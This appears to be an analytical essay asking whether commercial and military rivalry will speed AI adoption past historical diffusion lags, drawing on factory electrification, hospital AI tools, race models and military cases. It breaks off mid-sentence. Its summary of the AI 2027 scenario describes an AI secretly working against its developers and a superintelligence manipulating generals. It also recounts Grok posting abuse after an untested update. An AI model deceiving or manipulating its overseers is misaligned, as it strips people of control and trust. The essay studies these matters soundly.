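# Whether Competition and Military Rivalry Will Speed AI Adoption Past Its Usual Delays

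## What diffusion lags are and how outside pressure could shorten them

A diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and people using it widely and effectively. For general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which are used across most of an economy, the lag has usually been decades. Some writers expect artificial intelligence to take about as long. Others think it will spread faster, because companies that fear losing customers to rivals and governments that fear falling behind adversaries will take risks they would otherwise refuse. The people who run hospitals and armies would have much less time to notice and correct mistakes if AI changed those institutions over five years rather than forty.

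### Four stages of technological change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the slow view. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they distinguish four things that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention is developing a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation is making a product that people can use. Adoption is one person, team or firm deciding to use it. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes in how firms work, in social norms and in law. These definitions do not depend on their forecast.

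A medical example shows the difference. A laboratory releases a language model that can summarize a conversation. A software company uses the model to build an "ambient scribe", a program that listens to doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. A hospital buys the scribe. Then, if things go well, hospitals reorganize their work around it by deciding who checks the draft and when, how long an appointment should last, and what the doctor does with the time saved.

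Buying can be quick, but the results of use have been more modest. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from launching a scribe across an entire academic health system at once. Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 21 percent of whom had adopted a scribe, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). Adoption was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record and about half an extra visit a week. The trade outlet HIT Consultant reports that the minutes are per eight scheduled hours with patients, so the saving is a little under 3 percent of that time. Some of the difference may reflect which doctors took up the tool.

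AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI*, a summary from an association of nurse leaders, reports that clinicians at Providence, a health system based in Washington state, gradually spent less time writing notes after hours once they had an AI scribe. The researchers guess that clinicians at first checked the drafts in the evening, and did so less as the tool became part of their routine. That change could reflect learning or complacency, and the drop in minutes is not enough to tell which.

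### How American factories electrified

The standard example of a long lag comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he used the history of electric power to explain why measured productivity was barely growing despite a wave of innovations in microelectronics. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in the early 1880s, but the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards.

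*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories switched from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of what layout would have suited the work, and all the shafts and belts turned all day even if only a few machines were running. When owners first bought electric motors, they replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. In some textile mills, one large motor drove over a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts.

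From the 1890s, some factories used group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, eventually eliminated the shafts. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

Energy savings were a minor part of the gains. Devine puts the power bill at between half a percent and 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so an owner who looked only at his coal bill had little reason to hurry. The larger gains came from moving work through the building faster. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from adopters at technical meetings, so they probably left out those who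 were disappointed with the results. An owner had to redesign the factory to get the full benefit.

Electric motors took a generation to spread through American manufacturing. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that they supplied less than half a percent of the sector's mechanical horsepower at the end of the 1880s, roughly 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that the share passed one half around 1919 and neared 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital, then accelerated. It had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

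David and Wright attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to existing plants that still worked. It did not pay to scrap a serviceable factory to build an electric one. But after about 1914, electricity became much cheaper in real terms as regional utilities escaped municipal regulation and built large central stations. The war, and then legislation, ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices within about a decade. The 1920s were also a good time to raise money for new plants.

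Electrification is the favorite example of people who expect AI to spread slowly, but in David and Wright's account the lag ended partly because of shocks from outside the factory. The length of the delay depended on prices, law, and what else owners could do with their money, not just on the electric motor itself. This doesn't show that a rival or an enemy could have brought the productivity of the 1920s forward to 1895, when engineers were still working out how to arrange the motors.

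### Where the time goes

Adoption is slow partly because old equipment still works. David writes that any general-purpose technology also requires changes such as new skills, forms of organization, regulation and habits of mind, and he judges that putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". He adds that some of the effort goes into approaches that fail.

Learning and reorganization are hard to separate, and both can lower a firm's performance before they improve it. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and colleagues used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturers, from 2017 and 2021, to follow firms that adopted AI for jobs such as predicting equipment failures. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that adopters' productivity at first fell by 1.33 percentage points. After the researchers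 corrected for the tendency of firms with high expectations to adopt first, the estimated fall was around 60 points. That estimate is so much larger that it must depend heavily on the correction, which makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size. Over the four years between surveys, adopters tended to overtake the firms that had held back. Older firms suffered most in the short run, and nearly a third of their loss came from neglecting ordinary management practices, such as keeping track of production targets.

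Safety testing takes time because some faults appear only in use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One input in its training data was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had learned in part from the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

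Regulation often makes such testing a legal requirement, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. It can also delay a technology that everybody wants. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish slow but fairly predictable changes in users' habits from changes that need collective action, which may never happen. They point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not modernizing is clear.

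### What pressure can change

Outside pressure here means anything from a competitor's cheaper product to an invasion. It could affect the diffusion lag in four ways, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Money and production capacity are the easiest things for outside pressure to increase. A government at war can build factories, and a company that fears losing its market can replace equipment years before it wears out. The result is production scale-up, or making much more of an existing technology. Scale-up directly addresses the old-equipment problem that kept factories using steam-driven shafts. It does much less for absorption, the extent to which an organization can turn the technology it has acquired into better results.

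Pressure also changes how much risk people will accept. A hospital could put an AI scribe or a sepsis alarm into service after two weeks of trials instead of a year. That saves nearly a year if the tool is sound, but if it is bad, much of the harm falls on patients who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an externalized cost, and it is why competition can make competitors less cautious than society would choose, even when each is acting sensibly in its own interest.

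The law may forbid a risk that a hospital is willing to take. Governments can grant waivers, speed up approvals or suspend rules, but this shortens delays only to the extent that the law caused them. Waiving every rule on the sepsis tool, for example, would not have helped it detect the cases it missed.

Changing the organization itself is the difficult part. An emergency can help a good deal by giving managers the authority to overrule people who like things as they are, but managers still have to find out which new arrangement will work. Factory owners learned this through experiments across many industries, and an organization fighting for survival may have little attention to spare for experiments. Pressure can also speed adoption without reforming existing organizations, if they fail and new ones replace them. McElheran and colleagues' finding that younger firms lost less from adopting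 AI gives this some support.

Suppose a hospital needs one year to find the money for an AI system, two to test it, one to get approval and six to reorganize, one after another. Pressure that eliminated the first three delays would cut the lag from ten years to six. If it also halved the time for reorganization, the lag would be three years. Forecasters who agree about everything else will therefore give very different forecasts if they disagree about whether pressure changes working practices or only budgets and rules. And if the skipped testing would have caught a serious fault, the hospital may have to remove the system and start again.

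### Ways of measuring adoption

Claims about fast adoption often rest on purchases rather than use. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared firms' purchases and deployments of three kinds of software tool over time, and called the difference the assimilation gap. The gap was very wide for computer-aided software engineering tools, which were meant to automate parts of programming, and more moderate for relational databases. Anyone looking only at sales would have expected the software engineering tools to become far more widespread than their deployment warranted.

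Even a count of users can mislead, because someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with it all day. Economists call the share of potential users who have adopted a technology the extensive margin, and the amount each of them uses it the intensive margin. The two can differ widely. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, according to figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Hours of use also don't measure results, such as whether patients do better or factories produce more.

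The same caution applies to the evidence that lags are shrinking. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates adoption lags for 31 technologies across 139 countries and finds that the average fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. It measures the lag from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, which comes before wide and effective use. For recent mobile networks, it counts the people within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, and on that basis 4G took two years. The lag also depends on the starting point. Electric cars come out at 37 years because the count starts with a General Motors prototype of 1973. Lags have also fallen outside mobile networks, with the internet averaging 6 years and personal computers 14, against roughly 50 for the telephone and electricity. New technologies clearly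 reach countries sooner than they used to, but how quickly organizations absorb them is much less certain.

### The claim in dispute

Pressure could matter without eliminating the diffusion lag. A forty-year lag outlasts most careers, but if the lag were ten years, the same managers and regulators would have to deal with both the old system and the new. The claim to test is that rivalry brings AI into wide and effective use substantially sooner than the peacetime record implies, and that some of the time saved comes from giving up precautions. The opposing claim is that pressure mostly removes the short delays and barely shortens the long ones, especially reorganization.

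Both could be true in different sectors. A software company can change its tools without asking anyone's permission, and if the change goes badly it may lose a week's work. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, and its mistakes can kill patients. So an answer has to specify the sector, how many years outside pressure saves there, and any loss of safety that results. Evidence that spending has soared, or that every employee has an account, is relevant to the first of the four routes but has little bearing on the fourth.

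## The case that rivals and adversaries will force fast adoption

The argument that rivalry will speed up AI adoption is that even a small advantage for one side can push the other to follow. Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and one hands its routine claims to an AI system. It can then pay claims in an hour instead of a week, with fewer staff, and it cuts its prices. Managers at the other insurer may think the system is unsafe, but they are losing customers. They can buy a similar system now, or wait three years for proper evidence and risk going out of business first. Either way, AI ends up handling most of the claims in that market.

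The argument has three premises: early adopters gain an edge, rivals who see the edge must match it or lose, and those who wait for proof get beaten or replaced. If all three are true, the boldest organization in a sector sets the pace for the rest. A survey showing that nine in ten insurers distrust AI would then be a poor guide to what insurers will do.

Armies risk more than businesses do by waiting, and they know less about their rivals. An insurer can look up a competitor's prices, but a general usually can't see how well an enemy's AI works, so he may plan for the possibility that it works very well. An army may therefore hurry to adopt AI without the proof that a hospital would wait for, even if the enemy's advantage isn't real.

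### Bold companies and impatient employees

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, made this case against Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The forecasting group's members expect AI to begin improving itself within about ten years and regard that as their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. But Alexander also argues that AI will spread quickly for more ordinary reasons.

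Narayanan and Kapoor drew much of their evidence from tools that predict people's behavior or health, such as the sepsis alarm. Alexander replies that they were looking at the most conservative institutions, while the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. His example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In mid-2025 Grok's developer released an update that he describes as untested, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

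This episode is good evidence that a company can release AI carelessly and keep its users. It is weaker evidence that careless companies pressure their rivals to move faster, because Alexander doesn't show that X's more careful rivals lost anything by being cautious.

He also argues that individuals adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. To install a sepsis alarm, a hospital's medical director has to hold meetings, pay a vendor, connect the software to the hospital's records and send doctors to training, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what she has missed. Alexander says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He also cites surveys in which 62 percent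 of programmers used AI for coding and 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. He predicts that these figures will only rise.

The figures are more than a year old, and they mostly count users, not hours of use or results. They are also much higher than Rotenstein's count of clinicians using AI scribes, which institutions have to buy. That gap fits Alexander's claim that individuals adopt AI before institutions do. But a doctor who consults a chatbot is saving herself trouble, and she would probably do it even if her hospital had no competitors. So the figures are better evidence that adoption is fast than that competition causes it. Private use also doesn't change appointments, staffing or responsibility for errors.

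Alexander thinks three adopters matter most: the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Government staff could use AI to help change the rules that slow everyone else down. For the military, he cites $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department had just signed with four AI companies. He accepts that some offices will resist for decades, but thinks this matters little if the people above them got their jobs by using new technology well. He also concedes that industry faces more barriers, since adoption there may mean building robots and refitting factories.

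### How rivalry clears obstacles in *AI 2027*

Alexander also helped write the group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rivalry removes most of the obstacles to AI. It describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) present the scenario as one possible future, and their median forecasts were somewhat later than the dates in the story.

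Rivalry mostly affects decisions about risk at first. In the scenario, researchers at OpenBrain warn in October 2027 that its newest AI may be working against them. DeepCent is only two months behind, and in one of the scenario's two endings a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. The scenario's White House also prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

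The big changes outside the AI industry come in 2028. By then OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every field. It persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where the government waives red tape and AI acts as the central planner. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

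Kokotajlo and his coauthors cite the precedent of the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. They imagine a similar but faster conversion, because superintelligences would direct it. Converting car factories is a production scale-up, as defined earlier. In the scenario, the AI handles absorption by instructing workers, through phones and augmented-reality glasses, in every detail of building the new factories.

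The fastest adoption in *AI 2027* depends on superintelligence as well as rivalry. In late 2026 the Pentagon already has a Chinese rival, but bureaucracy and procurement rules still make it slow to integrate AI. Even in 2028, new medicines go through the Food and Drug Administration at a speed the scenario calls unprecedented but "excruciatingly slow". Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon can accept nearly all of the scenario's claims about rivalry and still expect hospitals to take decades to adopt AI.

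### Why armies may be less careful

The claim that armies will adopt AI quickly does not depend on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that military AI needs a separate analysis. He says armies lack much of what makes hospitals and banks careful.

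Even a small advantage in speed or precision helps in war, so armies prepare for the worst and adopt technology before they understand its limits. They can also use urgent procurement rules to skip the usual steps. Sullivan's evidence includes a Pentagon strategy that treats moving slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI.

He then argues that other people bear the consequences of the mistakes. A company that rushes out a bad hiring tool may face lawsuits, but taxpayers pay for a failed weapon. The $800 million that Alexander mentioned was four contracts worth up to $200 million each, with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the Pentagon can back several competing products and expect some to fail. Soldiers and civilians may suffer more serious harm, as in Ukraine, which lets foreign companies test weapons at the front.

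Sullivan's most troubling example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. He writes that tools called Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel") helped the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. That is roughly a 730-fold increase, though part of it may come from comparing quieter years with a war. Commentators have questioned whether the tools picked the right targets, and he calls their performance "unknown and hotly debated".

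This dispute is hard to settle because measuring an error rate requires knowing who was at each location. Armies often can't find out, and they classify much of what they do know. People also make many such errors without AI. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. A fair test would therefore compare the tools with human analysts working under the same pressure, but he doesn't make that comparison.

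Even perfect accuracy would not remove the concern. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage for each strike separately. A longer list of lawful targets allows more strikes in which some civilian deaths are legally acceptable, so total civilian deaths could rise a great deal without any single strike breaking the rule.

Secrecy may also lead rivals to copy tools that work badly, because a foreign general can hear that a tool generates 100 targets a day without hearing how many were wrong. But secrecy also deprives an army of outside criticism that would help it improve. Sullivan's argument therefore gives a better reason to expect armies to get AI systems to their units quickly than to expect the units to use them well. He wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon had already given frontier AI tools to millions of personnel, so Alexander's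 guess about the military has held up well on access.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could make developers less careful. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

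A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut only costs the team something if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and no team can do better by changing its safety alone:

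*s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

(If µ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.)

With µ and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same. Lowering *e* to one half reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

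Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if both know each other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

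People may not behave like the teams in a model, and there is a little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference.

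Players in the experiment were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and this result was fairly consistent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

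In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't watch a rival and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) lets firms respond to each other, and finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar for two firms. Racing is stable when the danger is low, slowing down together is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between.

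These results are less reassuring about ordinary uses of AI. In both of the newer models, a disaster harms all the firms, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the original model also gives every team a payoff of 0. But the harm from a faulty sepsis alarm or a wrongly chosen target falls mostly on others, so competitors have much less reason to slow down together.

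*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the original point about numbers, since each lab in its model also races harder when there are more labs. In its main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A research rule shared by all three labs would stretch this to 69 months. The 18-month figure is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and other inputs are also assumed, so the gap only illustrates what competition might do.

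### Whether having AI early gives an early edge

All these models are about building AI, and in the 2013 model the winner gets the whole prize as soon as it finishes. But people who use AI usually have to learn how to benefit from it. This makes the first premise, that early adopters gain an edge, the weakest part of the case for fast adoption.

If the first insurer's system approves fraudulent claims and its staff spend a year correcting them, the second insurer has no advantage to match. It can learn from those mistakes and buy a better system later, while competition hurts the firm that moved first. The manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied also tended to do worse before they did better. A mill owner who bought an electric motor in 1895 but kept the old shafts would not have forced his competitors to respond.

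An advantage also has to be hard to copy. In Gan's model, the race between labs ends if they all publish their findings at once, because none of them can get ahead. Two hospitals that buy the same AI scribe are in a somewhat similar position, since any lasting advantage would have to come from using it better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related doubt about the race between countries, arguing that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

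Alexander discusses a study that found AI made programmers slower. He thinks it helps his argument, because if people adopt AI this quickly when it slows them down, they will adopt it even faster when it works. That is a fair point about the speed of adoption. But if the study is right, programmers were adopting AI for some reason other than a real edge, and a firm that waited would have lost nothing.

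The best defense of the premise is that language models require less reorganization than electric motors did. Alexander points out that a lawyer can consult one much as she would consult a paralegal, without redesigning the firm. The argument is most convincing for AI developers, whose programmers can try a new model the day it is ready and quickly see whether their code runs. It is less convincing for a hospital, where the time an AI scribe saves helps little until someone changes the schedule. For armies, the argument remains uncertain. Israel quickly obtained far more targets, but Sullivan's figures don't show whether those targets brought it closer to winning.

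## The case that institutions stay slow even under rivalry, and where the two sides part

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can make companies careless. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines an AI arms race as rivals deploying increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, which lets risky firms drive out safer ones. They write that industries have often raced to the bottom on safety, but that governments know how to end such races. They also argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so better models won't remove them.

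### Races that regulation ended

Their historical examples date back about a century or more: American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. Companies in these industries saved money by neglecting safety because other people suffered the consequences. A steamboat passenger couldn't inspect the boiler before boarding, and a miner couldn't easily tell which pit was likely to collapse. Governments can respond to this kind of competition with inspections and standards, by requiring honest labels, or by making companies liable for injuries so that carelessness no longer gives them an advantage.

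This history is better evidence about how to make adoption safe than about how fast it will be. Steamboats spread while the race was still going on. Narayanan and Kapoor also date the race in mining to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the remedy can take a long time. They accept that regulators might act too late if AI spread very quickly. But as of early 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work, even where no regulation blocked it.

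Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example. Waymo had a reputation for cautious deployment and openness, and the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Critics often accused Tesla of testing its software on its customers. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor left its fate open. They think safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

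Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla is still hard to fit into the pattern. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with employees supervising in the cars. A regulator's power to revoke Cruise's license also contributed a lot to its decline, so Cruise is better evidence that regulators can punish a rushed launch than that customers will. Waymo's success does support the forecast of slow diffusion. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the two authors' essay, traces Waymo's development back 20 years and adds that its cars still weren't available for freeway trips. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025.

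In social media, by contrast, TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason for the difference is that people can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, while researchers still dispute how much harm a social media feed does. Harm from many uses of AI in hospitals and offices may also be hard to trace. If a sepsis alarm doesn't go off and the patient dies, she might have died anyway, so it takes a study of many patients to show that the alarm was at fault.

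Narayanan and Kapoor even expect competition to defeat a popular safeguard, the requirement that a person approve every decision an AI system makes. They write that either the approval will become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor will win. They put more trust in audits, continuous monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which keep more of the time automation saves.

They apply similar reasoning to countries. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mainly harms the country that built the reactor. Fear of accidents produced a backlash that held nuclear power back in many countries. A government that let its hospitals adopt unsafe AI would likewise harm its own citizens, so the two authors see no straightforward reason to expect an arms race in civilian AI. They concede that a government might accept this harm to help its AI industry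 win, but they had seen no sign of it. Talk of a race between the United States and China was about developing models, and the two authors had not seen a matching rush to use them.

But harm at home doesn't necessarily restrain the people who decide. A minister can announce a national success and a company can win the contract while patients bear the risk. Reactor accidents turned the public against nuclear power partly because they were frightening and easy to trace, whereas a slightly higher rate of missed diagnoses is neither frightening nor easy to trace.

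None of this answers Sullivan's argument about armies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

### Why some armies can't copy their rivals

Other writers argue that military adoption is slow. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, suggested that states quickly copy one another's military technology. Michael Horowitz (2018) replies in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that later research has found copying is far more complicated.

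Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires of the armed forces that want it. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology already has a commercial market. An innovation spreads slowly if it disrupts what an armed force regards as its main job or threatens the status of its leading officers.

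The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and valued carriers mostly as bases for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they realized that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield for launching attacks. Even after everyone knew this, carriers remained hard to use. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, despite its rivalry with the United States.

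Two American projects illustrate how the theory applies to AI. Project Maven uses image recognition to sort through drone video. It threatened no prestigious military career, so Horowitz considers it relatively easy to adopt. The X-47B was a drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it autonomously. The military never funded its production, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance, though cost and doubts about the aircraft may also have mattered. The United States had the same adversaries in both cases, so the strength of the rivalry doesn't explain the difference.

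According to adoption-capacity theory, armies should find it easier to change if they are younger, spend heavily on research or have a broad idea of their job. A rising power may therefore adopt AI quickly while the leading power hesitates, which Horowitz regards as a key way the balance of power shifts.

He also expected AI to spread fairly quickly between armies if its military uses stayed close to its commercial ones. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, dispute this for general-purpose technologies. An army can buy a few devices from abroad, but it needs a civilian economy with plenty of engineers, suppliers and infrastructure to benefit from electricity or AI across all its branches. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis and expect armies without such a base to fall further behind.

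Ding and Dafoe's main case is electricity. The important inventions came in the 1870s and 1880s. Armed forces eventually used electric power in searchlights, wireless telegraphs, submarines and the aiming of guns, but it took many decades to spread through their branches. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. They calculate that Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

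The European powers were rivals for much of this period and fought a world war in the middle of it, yet military electrification was still slow. This counts against any claim that rivalry eliminates the diffusion lag. It is weaker evidence on whether rivalry shortens the lag, because we can't observe how quickly the same militaries would have electrified in a peaceful Europe.

### What a worried government pays for

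Jeffrey Ding later extended the argument to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gains on its rivals much more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. Germany made famous breakthroughs in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools widely. Japan dominated parts of consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster and further through the American economy. Ding credits much of this to education that trains many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

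If Ding is right, rivalry may push governments to focus on invention when they should focus on diffusion. Policies that help a technology diffuse benefit many people a little, as he points out, while a push for breakthroughs in one industry benefits a smaller and more uniform group. A government in a hurry may find it easier to fund a record-breaking AI model than ten years of training for technicians. Invention would then speed up a lot and diffusion only slightly.

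Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, debate the book with its author. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight and leaves out politics. He also argues that if the lag lasts decades, even far-sighted politicians have little reason to act on it. David Kang doubts that the Japanese case is strong evidence about diffusion, because Japan's population was always too small for its economy to overtake America's. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since its economy reached 71 percent the size of America's in the early 1990s.

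Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most relevant objection when they ask whether wars are key precursors of diffusion. If they are, the schools and institutions that Ding treats as causes of diffusion may be partly products of rivalry. A country threatened by a rival might build them sooner, but a training system still takes years to produce engineers.

### Data and judgment in wartime

Pressure could also make AI harder to use. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI works well in business because of conditions that war tends to destroy. A ride-hailing company has standardized maps, records of earlier trips and a clear goal for its software. Stable institutions make this possible by maintaining data standards, enforcing agreements and settling disputes about goals. In war, the enemy hides and lies, each battle differs from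 the last, and politicians and officers on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

The article goes through eight conditions that favor automation by machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of digital examples, clear feedback on success, and a task that doesn't change quickly. The only condition that seems easier to meet in war is tolerance for error, and even that disappears in a hostage rescue or an operation with nuclear weapons. An army that used AI to speed up the fighting would make its own AI less reliable, because the task would then change faster.

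In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software realistically before a war, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Programmers normally made military software reliable by fixing it in the field, and some flew to navy ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such fixes.

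Parnas's objection is much weaker in a war that lasts for years, because engineers can repair a drone's software after each day's flights. The article accepts that AI can work where military problems are stable and well defined, as in much of logistics, administration and intelligence. It dates from the early days of ChatGPT and treats modern AI as a tool for prediction, so its list is a poor guide to what current models can do. But better models still can't make commanders agree on their aims or stop the enemy from supplying false data.

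### A model of two rivals

A small model can put both sides' arguments in the same terms. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Two equal rivals each choose whether to field an AI system now or wait until it is safe. The model has four quantities:

- *G* is the edge that one rival would gain by fielding alone and using the system fully. The other rival loses the same amount.
- *a* is the share of that edge the organization can absorb, from 0 to 1.
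- *D* is the expected damage from accidents if a rival fields now.
- *s* is the share of *D* that the adopter bears. The rest falls on outsiders.

If one side fields and the other waits, the first gets *a* × *G* − *s* × *D* and the second loses *a* × *G*. If both field, their edges cancel out and each is left with a loss of *s* × *D*. If both wait, each gets zero. So whatever the other side does, fielding improves a rival's position by *a* × *G* and costs it *s* × *D*. Fielding now is the better choice when

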